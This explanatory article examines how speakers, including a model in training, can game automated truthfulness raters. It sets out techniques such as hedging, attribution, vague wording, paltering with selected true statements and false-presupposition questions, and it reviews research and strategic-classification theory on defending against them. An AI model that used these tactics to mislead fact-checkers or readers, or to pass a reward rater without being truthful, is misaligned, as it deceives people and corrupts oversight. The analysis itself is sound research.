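# Strategic speakers and the robustness of automated truthfulness judgments

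## Automated truthfulness ratings and the speakers who face them

An automated truthfulness rating is a computer system's judgment of whether a claim is accurate. It can be a label such as "true" or "false", a score out of 100, or a chatbot's short reply to someone who asks whether a post is accurate. Researchers in language processing call this task automated fact-checking. Anyone with a phone can now get a rough version of it from ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, which run on large language models.

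The rater is the system that gives the verdict. The speaker is whoever makes the claim and gains from a good verdict, such as a politician, a company, an anonymous account, or another AI model. A claim passes when the rater judges it favourably. Most tests of raters use claims written with no particular rater in mind. Once ratings matter, speakers have a reason to tailor their claims to the rater, and accuracy on the test claims may then be a poor guide to accuracy on the tailored ones.

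### From a message to a verdict

Suppose a mayor posts, "Our new bus lanes have cut journey times by a fifth, they paid for themselves within a year, and this is now the best city in the country to live in." Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, describe a standard pipeline for checking a post like this, with four stages: claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification.

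Claim detection picks out the statements worth checking. It considers whether a statement is specific enough to check and whether anyone would be harmed, or change their opinion, if it were false. This step removes the mayor's remark about the best city, because it is an opinion, and keeps the statements about journey times and costs.

Many raters then split what is left into small claims that each assert one thing. FActScore, a well-known method, breaks a long text into single facts and reports the share that a reference source supports. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) adapted it to score 11 language models on questions citizens might ask about British government services. Splitting makes checking easier, but somebody must decide how to combine the verdicts into one rating. A message with nine trivial truths and one central falsehood scores 90% if the rater averages the verdicts, but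 fails if the rater requires every claim to be true.

The next step is retrieval, in which the rater searches a fixed collection of documents, or the open web, for evidence about each claim. In the mayor's case, this might include the transport authority's timing data and the city's accounts. The rater then compares the claim with the evidence and assigns a label. The labels in FEVER, one of the most widely studied test sets in the field, are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, uses a six-point scale from "True" down to "Pants on Fire". Some raters also explain in writing how the evidence led to the verdict.

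Each stage works on the output of the one before it, so an early mistake affects every later stage. If the retrieval step finds timing data for the wrong bus route, the verdict will be wrong even if the comparison of claim and evidence is flawless.

### What the rater has to go on

Some raters run only part of the pipeline. A claim-only rater receives only the text of the claim, so it relies on what its model learned in training and on how the claim sounds. An evidence-supplied rater also receives documents that somebody has selected. A search-enabled language model searches online for its own evidence.

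In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's six labels on more than 6,000 claims it had already judged. They scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and mistaken uses of each label, and counts every label equally. Standard models that saw only the claim and the name of its originator scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models built to reason at length before answering did little better; where scores improved, the average gain was 0.06. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for its smaller version, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and rarely cited any page.

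Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles made the largest difference, and the best standard model reached 0.90 with them. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information and reason well enough once they have it.

The experiment gives limited support for that conclusion. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the retrieval system placed the matching summary among the top three results 96% of the time, so a model could score well by copying the verdict. The experiment does show that a rater performs far better when a competent human has already checked the claim and the rater can find the result. The scores are also out of date, because the models are from 2024 and early 2025.

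The type of rater also determines what a speaker can try to influence. With a claim-only rater, a speaker can change only the wording. When the rater uses evidence, the wording also affects which evidence it finds, since the claim is usually the search query. If the rater searches the open web, a determined speaker can try to plant evidence there too. Liu and colleagues treat tampering with evidence and tampering with claims as separate families of attacks.

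### Where people use ratings

Fact-checking organisations use AI mostly as an assistant. Full Fact (2026), Britain's independent fact-checking charity, employs human checkers and also builds AI tools, including one that uses generative AI to track government promises. According to JournalismAI's *Full Fact*, a case study of that tool, the charity's principle is that AI never replaces human judgment and that every output links to its sources. Other organisations are trying out more uses, and DeVerna and colleagues give the example of Snopes, an American fact-checking site that has been testing language models on political claims.

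The role of automated checking on social media platforms is less settled. Meta has ended its partnerships with professional fact-checkers and now relies on users to write corrections. Liu and colleagues expect changes like this to increase reliance on automated checking. They may be right, but for now volunteers are replacing the professionals.

Chatbots probably have the widest reach. People paste in a post and ask whether it is true, or type the question into a search engine and read the AI-written summary at the top. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for those summaries, though presumably most users are not checking a claim.

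AI developers can also use ratings where the public never sees them, by making a rater's score part of the reward in training. The speaker is then the model being trained. It writes answers, the rater scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common.

### Accuracy when nobody is trying to fool the rater

Much evidence from 2026 bears on how well current chatbots judge truthfulness before any speaker adapts, but it is hard to combine because most of it concerns answers to questions rather than verdicts on claims.

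The closest match to a rater's job is a trial that Full Fact began in February 2026. Its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutrally phrased question about a claim shortly before publishing a fact check of it, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Of the 33, 27 involved pictures or video. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real, and Grok mistook old footage of a fire in Saudi Arabia for an attack on Tel Aviv.

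Full Fact counted the errors but not the questions, so the trial gives no error rate. Google complained that Full Fact had reached out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims on a retest. OpenAI made a similar point about the channel, and added that the prompts contained links to social media posts when the image or video file itself would have mattered. These are fair complaints about the size of the problem for ordinary users, but they do less to explain why several models corrected themselves after publication, citing Full Fact's articles. As in the PolitiFact experiment, the models did better once a human had checked the claims, which has not yet happened when a new false claim reaches the rater.

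Full Fact has since started a regular benchmark. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic topics. But some presented outdated figures as current, and several gave rules that hold in one part of the United Kingdom as if they held in all four nations. One model failed to produce a coherent answer. Twenty-two questions are too few for a general accuracy figure, but daily repetition shows that the same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next, which a single test would miss.

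Larger tests have measured how much models differ in accuracy. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, examined 2,400 responses to prompts about American elections. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete information 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while four other models fell between 61% and 66%. Responses that missed this standard were not all false, since 16% of all responses were accurate but left out something a voter would need. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a test on news topics in which about 30% of responses contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT had the lowest error rate, 9%, followed by Gemini at 25%, Claude at 41% and Grok at 43%.

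Claude had the highest average score for source quality in the evaluation, yet more than four in ten of its answers contained an error. This is puzzling if access to good information is the main bottleneck. Good sources evidently do not guarantee a good answer, at least when the answer is long enough to contain many small facts.

Results are more encouraging for claims that are already notorious. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which reports an experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives from foreign states. AI summaries in search results did less well but still pushed back more often than not.

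So a current chatbot is a useful but uneven rater, strongest on well-documented claims and weaker on new ones, especially images. None of these figures measures how well it would do against someone who had rewritten a false claim until it passed.

### What a speaker gains, and Goodhart's law

Speakers have good reason to try to pass these ratings. Liu and colleagues cite experimental evidence that warning labels reduce both belief in false claims and the sharing of them, even among people who deeply distrust fact-checkers. A speaker who passes avoids the label and may gain an endorsement to quote, which may bring a company sales or a candidate votes. An AI model in training has no audience to win over, but reward also pushes it towards passing.

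In *Truthful AI*, Owain Evans and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard of truthfulness that would judge AI systems by what they assert, without having to settle what they believe or intend. The standard would forbid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. They imagined institutions that would test systems before release and rule on their statements afterwards. Such institutions would need to rate a vast number of statements, which makes an automated rater attractive. The developers of the rated systems would then have a strong interest in how that rater behaves.

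The general worry is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down when governments used them for control. The broader modern version is that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it measured once people benefit from scoring well on it.

In ordinary writing, true claims may more often come with precise figures, careful qualifications and a named source, because people who have evidence tend to write that way. A rater that learns this association will do well on ordinary writing. But a speaker with no evidence can add a precise figure, a qualification and a source in a few minutes. The association then weakens, even though the rater has not changed.

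Goodhart's law describes a tendency, so it doesn't hold in every case. A speaker might respond to a demanding rater by checking the facts and correcting the claim, and then the rating has done some good. How much a rating degrades depends on whether speakers find it easier to do this or to game the rating.

### How much a rating tells its reader

We can measure the loss by a rating's informativeness, which is how much a reader learns from it about whether the claim is true. If a rater passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, then out of 1,000 claims, half of them true, it passes 450 true claims and 50 false ones. A reader who sees that a claim has passed can therefore be 90% confident that it is true, up from 50% before seeing the rating.

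If speakers reword their false claims so that 60% of them pass, the rater still passes 450 true claims but now also passes 300 false ones, so only 60% of passed claims are true. If 90% of false claims pass, the same rate as for true claims, that share falls to 50%, the same as before rating.

| False claims that pass | True claims passed | False claims passed | Chance that a passed claim is true | Information per rating |
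|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 60% | 450 | 300 | 60% | 0.09 bits |
| 90% | 450 | 450 | 50% | 0 bits |

The last column gives the mutual information between rating and truth, a standard measure of how much knowing the rating reduces uncertainty about the truth. A perfect rater would supply one bit per claim here. When accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the rater still does better than a coin toss, but mutual information falls from 0.53 to 0.09 bits, a loss of five-sixths.

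The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If a share *p* of claims is true, and the rater passes a share *t* of true claims and *f* of false ones, then

chance that a passed claim is true = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *f* equals *t*, the expression reduces to *p*, which the reader already knew. The damage also depends on the share of claims that are true. If only one claim in five is true, the same rise in *f* from 10% to 60% lowers the probability that a passed claim is true from 69% to 27%.

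A rater with a known error rate is good enough if its errors are random, because they average out over many claims. Suppose a rater errs on a random 10% of claims, and a speaker tells the truth 80% of the time. Over a long record, the rater will pass about 74% of the speaker's claims, and a reader who knows the error rate can calculate the 80% from that figure. Using a panel also helps, since if three raters each err independently on 10% of claims, their majority verdict is wrong on fewer than 3%.

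When speakers seek out a rater's errors, however, a less truthful speaker can rank higher. Suppose a second speaker tells the truth only half the time but rewords false claims well enough that 60% of them pass. This speaker's claims pass 75% of the time overall, slightly more often than the more truthful speaker's. A longer record will only make readers more confident in the wrong ranking. A panel of three raters won't help much either if the wording exploits a weakness they all share.

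A speaker who can test several drafts of a false claim needs only one to pass, so they can exploit even a rater whose errors are rare and purely random. If each draft has an independent 10% chance of passing, a speaker who tests nine has a 61% chance of finding at least one to publish. Real drafts of the same claim are not independent, and a rater with solid evidence against the claim may reject all nine.

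## How a speaker can pass without becoming more truthful

Suppose the mayor posts that "our new bus lanes have cut journey times by a fifth". According to the transport authority's data, journeys became only 5% shorter on average. On one of the twenty routes, the number 12, journey times did fall by a fifth, from 30 minutes to 24. A rater with access to the data rejects the claim, and the mayor wants the next version of the post to pass.

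The table sorts the mayor's options for raising the rating into improvements, which work by making the message more truthful, and gaming, which raises the rating without doing so. It assumes that the rater checks each claim separately and that the reader trusts the mayor.

### Eight ways to change one false claim

| Response | New wording | What it literally asserts | What a reader probably concludes | Verdict | Kind of change |
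|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct it | "The new lanes have cut journey times by 5%." | A 5% cut | A small cut | True | Improvement |
| Drop it | No mention of journey times | Nothing | Nothing | None | Improvement, but the reader learns nothing |
| Make it vague | "The new lanes have made journeys much faster." | A large cut of no stated size | A large cut | Often none, because it is too vague to check | Gaming |
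| Hedge it | "The new lanes may have cut journey times by up to a fifth." | A cut of at most a fifth is possible | A cut of about a fifth | True or unverifiable | Gaming |
| Attribute it | "Our transport chief says the lanes have cut journey times by a fifth." | The chief said so | A cut of a fifth, on good authority | True, if the rater checks only whether the chief said it | Gaming |
| Ask it | "Have our new lanes cut journey times by a fifth?" | Nothing | Probably a cut of a fifth | None, or a verdict on the claim inside the question | Gaming |
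| Reword it | "Thanks to the new lanes, bus trips take 20% less time." | A cut of a fifth | A cut of a fifth | False, unless the new wording confuses the rater | Gaming, if it passes |
| Replace it with true statements | "We opened ten bus lanes last year. The number 12 now takes 24 minutes, down from 30." | Two facts about lanes and one route | A cut of a fifth across the city | True for every claim | Gaming |

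You can't always tell from the wording alone whether a change is gaming. If the authority had timed only a few buses, and its figures were consistent with anything from no change to a cut of a fifth, the hedged version would be an improvement because it would describe the evidence better than the original did. Attribution is also an improvement when the speaker has only somebody else's word for the claim.

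The vague version exploits claim detection, the stage of the pipeline that sets aside statements too vague to check. Italian politicians moved towards unverifiable statements when fact-checkers rated them. The reworded version is the only one in the table that still asserts the original falsehood, so it passes only if the rater makes a mistake. Tools such as AtomEval check that a rewrite keeps the false claim.

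Hedges and questions have less predictable effects. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of language models as checkers of Chinese misinformation, more than 60% of 362 errors of one type came from misreading subtle cues such as qualifiers and negations. But turning claims into questions made the models fabricate less. A speaker who asks "Have our lanes cut journey times by a fifth?" may therefore get a more careful check than one who states this as fact.

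A speaker has a better chance of passing with a question that takes the falsehood for granted, such as "How did our lanes cut journey times by a fifth?" *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports that a GPT model rejected 84% of such falsehoods, while a Mistral model rejected 2% and accepted 92%. The models were replying to users rather than giving formal verdicts, but chatbots give many of their ratings in such replies.

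Suppose the mayor's other checkable claim, that the lanes paid for themselves within a year, is true. A rater that reports the share of true claims gives the original post 50%. It gives 100% to the corrected post, to the post that drops the claim, and to the post about the number 12. The mayor can therefore choose whichever of the three impresses voters most, which is unlikely to be the correction.

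### What a message implies

In 1975 the British philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners understand more from a sentence than its literal meaning. They assume the speaker is trying to be helpful, which means being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys by relying on this assumption.

A voter who reads the last version in the table can infer that the other routes probably improved by about as much as the number 12. The mayor mentions the number 12 straight after the new lanes, so the voter assumes that its journey time is relevant to how well the lanes work, and that a helpful speaker would have said if the route were exceptional. The mayor never asserts that the other routes improved, and could add "most other routes barely changed" without contradicting the post, which is a standard sign of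 an implicature.

A claim-by-claim rater splits the post into statements about the number of lanes, the current journey time and the earlier journey time. It finds the data and correctly marks each statement true, so a more accurate rater would return the same verdicts. A better way of combining the verdicts wouldn't help either, because an honest post with the same number of true claims produces an identical set.

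In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue that raters can accept misleading claims when they translate claims into formal logic and test whether they follow from known facts. Suppose the only known fact is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. The rater must accept "tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%", because "A or B" follows from "A". But readers will take the sentence to mean that other countries may face a rise, which the known fact doesn't support.

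Their remedy is to have a language model list the conclusions that readers would probably draw, check each one, and lower the rating for every conclusion that the facts don't support. The idea is sensible, but they offer only examples and no experiment. They also concede that the model may invent conclusions that no reader would draw, which would lower an honest speaker's rating for something the speaker neither wrote nor implied.

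*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, accepts the objection to literal checking but notes that it has less force when a claim is arithmetical. One system that checks financial claims against company filings accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. A company would find it hard to get a false profit figure past this system, but it could still publish only the true figure for its one good quarter.

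### Paltering and its effect on people

Paltering means misleading people with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which is failing to correct someone's mistake. The paper's opening example is Bill Clinton's 1998 reply to a question about Monica Lewinsky, "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the reply true.

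In their main negotiation experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land that was worth much more if the buyer planned to build commercial property on it. The buyers, who were secretly working for the researchers, did plan to. When the students asked about this, some buyers told the truth, some lied that they would build homes, and others paltered with replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

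Of the sellers who heard the truth, 92% expected commercial development, compared with 8% of those who heard the palter and 3% of those who heard the lie. The lowest price sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. The study was too small to show that paltering works exactly as well as lying, but paltering clearly came close. A literal rater would have marked the palter true and the lie false, although both left sellers with almost the same belief.

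People also seem to feel less guilty about paltering than about lying. In another experiment, 550 online participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. Each chose between admitting this and sending one misleading message. 55% sent the message when it was a lie that brought an 80% chance of a $1 bonus, while 71% sent it when it was a palter about how smoothly the car drove, even though the chance was only 60%. So a rater that catches only lies misses the kind of deception that people are more willing to use.

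In the paper's best-known but least secure result, 52% of 184 executives said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said the same of lying. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is part of a project in which researchers who had published with Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, recorded who had handled the data. Three of her four co-authors on the paper said she helped collect the data for the executive survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth did not know. One of them has posted the survey data for others to check.

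When the researchers revealed the buyer's real plans, the sellers' trust fell by about two points on a seven-point scale, whether the buyer had paltered or lied. In a separate online study with 155 participants, people judged an exposed palterer to be as unethical as an exposed liar. But both reactions depend on someone exposing the palter, and a rating of "true" makes that less likely.

All this evidence comes from negotiations, where the speakers were mostly answering a direct question. Political advertising offers a rough comparison. Adair (2012) reported in *Half-truths fill the air* that "Half True" made up 22% of PolitiFact's national ratings but 32% of its ratings of campaign advertisements, while the two lowest ratings made up 29% overall but 18% for advertisements. Fact-checkers choose which claims to rate, so these are not the proportions among all advertisements. Still, one would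 expect this pattern if campaigns word their advertisements with fact-checkers in mind.

### AI raters and misleading text made of true statements

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The reordered version puts the outing first, so it appears to have provoked the violence.

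The researchers set the difficulty by varying the share of event pairs in the wrong order, from 80–90% in the easiest version to 5–15% in the hardest. Human checkers reviewed 200 of the misleading summaries and found that nearly all kept the original events intact while changing the meaning.

Each rater's score was the probability that it would rank an accurate summary above a misleading one, so guessing would score 50%. The best existing rater, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text at once, scored 64.2%. FActScore, which splits a text into single facts, scored 50.5% using the same model. Splitting the text discards the order of events before any facts are checked, so a stronger model would not fix the method.

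Zheng and colleagues also built their own rater, DoveScore, which checks the individual facts and then compares the order of events with the source. It scored 65.3%, far above FActScore but only about one point above having GPT-4o mini read everything.

Many of the misleading summaries in MontageLie arguably assert a false sequence, because the model that wrote them was instructed to present each event as happening after the one before. MontageLie is therefore not a pure test of paltering, and these summaries should be easier to catch than the mayor's post, in which every assertion is true. The models tested are also small by current standards, and today's best would probably score higher when reading the whole text.

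Work on half-truths comes closer to the mayor's case. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, assembled about 15,000 political claims from PolitiFact and marked which evidence each claim left out. Their method, TRACER, infers what the claim is meant to make readers believe and checks whether the omitted evidence undermines it. When they added this step to two existing raters, F1 for the "half-true" label rose from 53 to 60 out of 100 for one rater and from 44 to 60 for the other.

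Even then, about half of the claims these raters called half-true belonged under another label. Such raters would sometimes mark down a fair but short account for omitting details that don't matter. The task was also easier than real rating in one important way, since the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, where a journalist had already found the missing context.

A follow-up, *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), made raters search for evidence among about 42,000 documents. Two existing methods scored 34 and 40 on half-truths. The paper's own system, RADAR, has one AI agent argue for the claim and another look for missing context before a third gives the verdict. It scored 57, against 42 for a version with a single agent. On a second dataset, where the label closest to "half-truth" combines cherry-picking with conflicting evidence, RADAR scored only 24. Asking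 explicitly what a claim leaves out clearly helps, but these raters remain much weaker on half-truths than on plain falsehoods, where RADAR scored 88 and 85 on the two datasets.

True statements can also mislead a model that is looking for an answer itself. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, asking each question once on its own and once with a true but irrelevant hint. One question asked for the nationality of a writer's first wife, who was Swiss, and the hint described his later marriage to a German. Such hints cut accuracy by 25% on average across nine models. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with news previews that pair a picture with a headline. Open models often miss previews that are accurate but misleading because of what they omit.

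In *Beyond Belief* (2026), language models wrote 10,794 pieces of content meant to mislead, and an AI judge kept the 76% that seemed credible and shareable. An audit of 150 of the kept pieces found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. Content can therefore satisfy a judge of credibility without containing anything a fact-checker could refute. The audit doesn't show that the judge filtered out falsehoods, since the writing models may have produced few to begin with.

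### Silence, vagueness and exaggeration

Economists have for decades studied a similar problem, in which a speaker who knows something chooses what to say to win a favorable judgment from an audience. How much the audience learns depends on whether the speaker can lie, what the speaker loses by lying, and how the audience interprets silence.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in 1981 in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable. To see why this leads speakers to disclose what they know, suppose the cut in journey times is equally likely to be 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20%, and the mayor can either publish the true figure or say nothing.

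If every mayor stayed silent, voters would guess the average, 10%. A mayor with 15 or 20% would therefore publish. Voters who understand this take silence to mean 0, 5 or 10%, which averages 5%, so a mayor with 10% publishes too. Silence then means 0 or 5%, which averages 2.5%, so a mayor with 5% also publishes. Only a mayor with 0% stays silent, and voters correctly interpret the silence as 0%.

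This reasoning works only if publishing costs nothing and voters notice that the figure is missing, know that the mayor has it, and know that the mayor would like to look good. A person scrolling through dozens of posts is unlikely to know all this, and often can't tell whether a speaker has the relevant data.

That last doubt is enough to break the chain of reasoning. Suppose there is an even chance that the mayor has no data. Silence could then come from a mayor who knows nothing, for whom the expected cut is 10%, or from one who is hiding a figure of 0 or 5%. Weighing these possibilities, even perfectly rational voters would estimate about 7.9%, so our mayor, whose true figure is 5%, gains by keeping quiet. The mayor would gain more if voters never thought about what is missing, because they would go on assuming 10%.

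In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, by contrast, the speaker can lie without penalty and nobody can verify what is said. Suppose the cut can be any figure from 0 to 20%, all equally likely, and the mayor wants voters to believe it is two percentage points larger than it is. If voters believed exact figures, every mayor would add two points, so voters cannot trust exact figures.

Vague words can still carry some information. Voters can take "modest" to mean a cut below 6% and guess 3%, and take "substantial" to mean a larger cut and guess 13%. A mayor whose true figure is exactly 6% would like voters to believe 8%, which is equally far from both guesses. Mayors with lower figures prefer "modest" and mayors with higher figures prefer "substantial", so both words are credible. The more the mayor wants to exaggerate, the less voters can learn, and once the mayor wants to add five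 points or more, they learn nothing from the mayor's words.

Most real speakers can lie, but lying may bring penalties, take effort or trouble their conscience. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models this burden as growing at an increasing rate as a claim moves away from the truth. Almost every speaker then exaggerates. A mayor with a cut of 5% might claim 8%, and voters who know how much mayors exaggerate would read 8% as 5%. The mayor gains nothing by exaggerating but can't safely stop, because voters would discount an honest 5% too. Speakers with the best results can't exaggerate beyond the highest possible claim, so their claims bunch at the top and voters can't tell them apart.

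This model has some laboratory support. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let people communicate through free messages or by giving up money to make a message more credible. Kartik's theory fitted the results best of those they compared.

A rater that catches false figures raises the cost of lying. In Kartik's model this reduces exaggeration, and a very high cost brings speakers close to the plain truth. This is an argument for automated ratings, even imperfect ones. But Kartik also considers speakers who can be vague or silent without penalty. For them, a high cost of lying produces full disclosure only if the audience is as sceptical as Milgrom's buyers. The mayor does better to publish the 5% if voters assume the worst when they read "much faster". But if they take it to mean about 20%, the mayor does better to leave the figure out, and a claim-by-claim rater will find nothing false in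 the post.

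## Strategic classification and the response to a published rule

Kartik's voters know how much mayors exaggerate, so they discount what they read. The designer of an automated rater can do something similar by predicting how speakers will react to the rater's rule. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, and *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model.

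"Strategic Classification" opens with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books should help a school predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, so once parents learn that the number matters, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

### The rater moves first

The model is a game with two moves. First, the rater publishes a rule *f*, which gives 1 to messages that pass and 0 to the rest. The speaker starts with a message that has features *x*, meaning anything the rater can measure, such as the message's length or its agreement with official data. Knowing the rule, the speaker can switch to a message with features *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The speaker's best response is the *y* that maximises

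*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

A speaker whose message already passes leaves it unchanged. Any other speaker looks for the passing version that takes the least effort to produce, and adopts it if the benefit of passing outweighs that effort. Hardt and colleagues assume that speakers know the rule, since secret rules tend to leak and outsiders can often work them out from the verdicts.

The rater's designer wants it to judge as many of the original messages correctly as possible. If the designer fits the rule to ordinary writing, every false claim that speakers can easily make look like a passing one will pass. The designer should instead work out which messages speakers would send in response to each possible rule, and choose the rule that gives the most correct verdicts on those messages.

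Hardt and colleagues prove that for some costs, no efficient algorithm for that search can reliably get close to the best rule unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). The search becomes manageable if costs are separable, which means that *c*(*x*, *y*) equals *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*), or zero if that is negative. Each message then has something like its own cost, and the speaker bears the difference. For example, a family with 50 books that wants 100 pays for 50 more.

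Under separable costs, everyone who must change their message to pass will aim for the passing version with the lowest cost. However intricate the rule is, only the speakers for whom that version is worth its cost will pass. The designer can therefore replace the rule with a single cutoff on a message's cost, and find the best cutoff by trying each one on examples with known answers.

This convenience is a drawback for truthfulness ratings because the final verdict now depends on the original message only through how hard that message is to produce. No cutoff can separate true claims from false ones that were originally just as hard to produce. Even a feature that predicts truth very well in ordinary writing is useless if any speaker can add it without effort.

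Anticipating how people will respond to a classifier can still make it much more accurate. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) simulated users gaming a classifier on a spam dataset where guessing would be right half the time. An ordinary classifier was right 81% of the time on unaltered data, but only about 54% of the time once the simulated users could respond. A classifier trained to anticipate their response, using the correct costs to users of changing their data, was right about 80% of the time.

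### A cutoff of 0.6

Suppose a rater scores claims from 0 to 1 and passes those that score at least 0.6, the best cutoff for ordinary writing. A speaker gains 1 from passing and loses 5 for each point added to the score by faking. The speaker can therefore raise a score by up to 1/5, or 0.2, without a net loss. For simplicity, assume that speakers who would break even choose to fake the higher score.

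If the cutoff stays at 0.6, every claim that starts at 0.4 or above will pass. If the rater raises it to 0.8, a claim that starts at 0.6 can just reach it, but one that starts at 0.59 can't, so its speaker leaves it unchanged. The claims that pass are exactly those that would have passed at 0.6 if nobody had gamed the rating. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves more generally that, for rules that add up weighted features, raising the cutoff by the maximum distance speakers are willing to move restores the original sorting.

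The fix works because all speakers face the same cost. If some are better at gaming and have a cost of only 2.5 per point, they can raise their scores by 0.4.

| Claim | Original score | Cost per point | Highest affordable score | Verdict at a cutoff of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.45 | 2.5 | 0.85 | Passes |
| True | 0.55 | 5 | 0.75 | Fails |

Without gaming, neither claim would have passed a cutoff of 0.6, so the rater was already wrong about the true one. With gaming, it is wrong about both and scores the false claim higher, so any cutoff low enough to pass the true claim would also pass the false one. A cutoff of 1 would stop the better gamers from passing claims that started below 0.6, but everyone else's claims would need to start at 0.8 or above to pass.

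The rating has begun to measure speakers' ability to game it as well as the truth of what they say. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a hiring model, where every feasible screening rule loses information as applicants become more unequal in their ability to manipulate their applications.

### What a stricter cutoff costs honest speakers

Even when all speakers face the same cost, the higher cutoff burdens some who make true claims. A true claim that scores 0.7 used to pass as written. To pass at a cutoff of 0.8, its speaker must spend 0.5, half of what passing is worth, on changes that make the claim no truer.

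*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this harm as the social burden, which for claims is the average cost of getting a true claim to pass, whether or not the speaker chooses to incur it. Suppose three true claims start with scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and raising a score by 0.1 costs 0.5. At a cutoff of 0.6, only the first claim has to be raised, at a cost of 0.5, so the burden is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. At a cutoff of 0.8, raising the first costs 1.5 and raising the second costs 0.5, so the burden is 2/3, or about 0.67, four times as large.

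Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general when looking better always takes more effort and looking worse takes none. Any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary cutoff once people respond also imposes a larger burden. Designers who care about both might choose a cutoff between the ordinary one and the most accurate one. They could also raise the cutoff gradually, because people take time to learn to game a rule. The paper's example is self-published romance authors, who used private chat groups to share tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations.

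The burden also falls unevenly. If one group needs twice as much effort as another to gain a point, its burden is twice as large, and the gap between them grows as the cutoff rises. Even if the effort per point is equal, the burden may not be, because the honest members of one group may start with lower scores. For instance, careful job applicants writing in a second language make grammatical errors, as careless applicants do. A truthfulness rater that had learned to trust polished prose would similarly penalise truthful people whose writing is less polished.

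In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. When the researchers simulated a lender raising its cutoff, the gap in burden widened.

### Making correction the best response

Restoring the original sorting is the right goal only if every change speakers make is gaming. If the mayor corrects "a fifth" to "5%", the new post deserves to pass even though the old one didn't. A designer might therefore prefer a rule that makes correcting the claim the speaker's best response.

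Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when this is possible. In their example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. A student can improve both grades by studying, or only one by cheating on the test or copying the homework.

Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, cheating is the best use of time. But if the two count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 marks to the average, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as neither the test nor the homework carries more than two-thirds of the weight. So the teacher can get students to study even though studying is never the fastest way to raise either mark.

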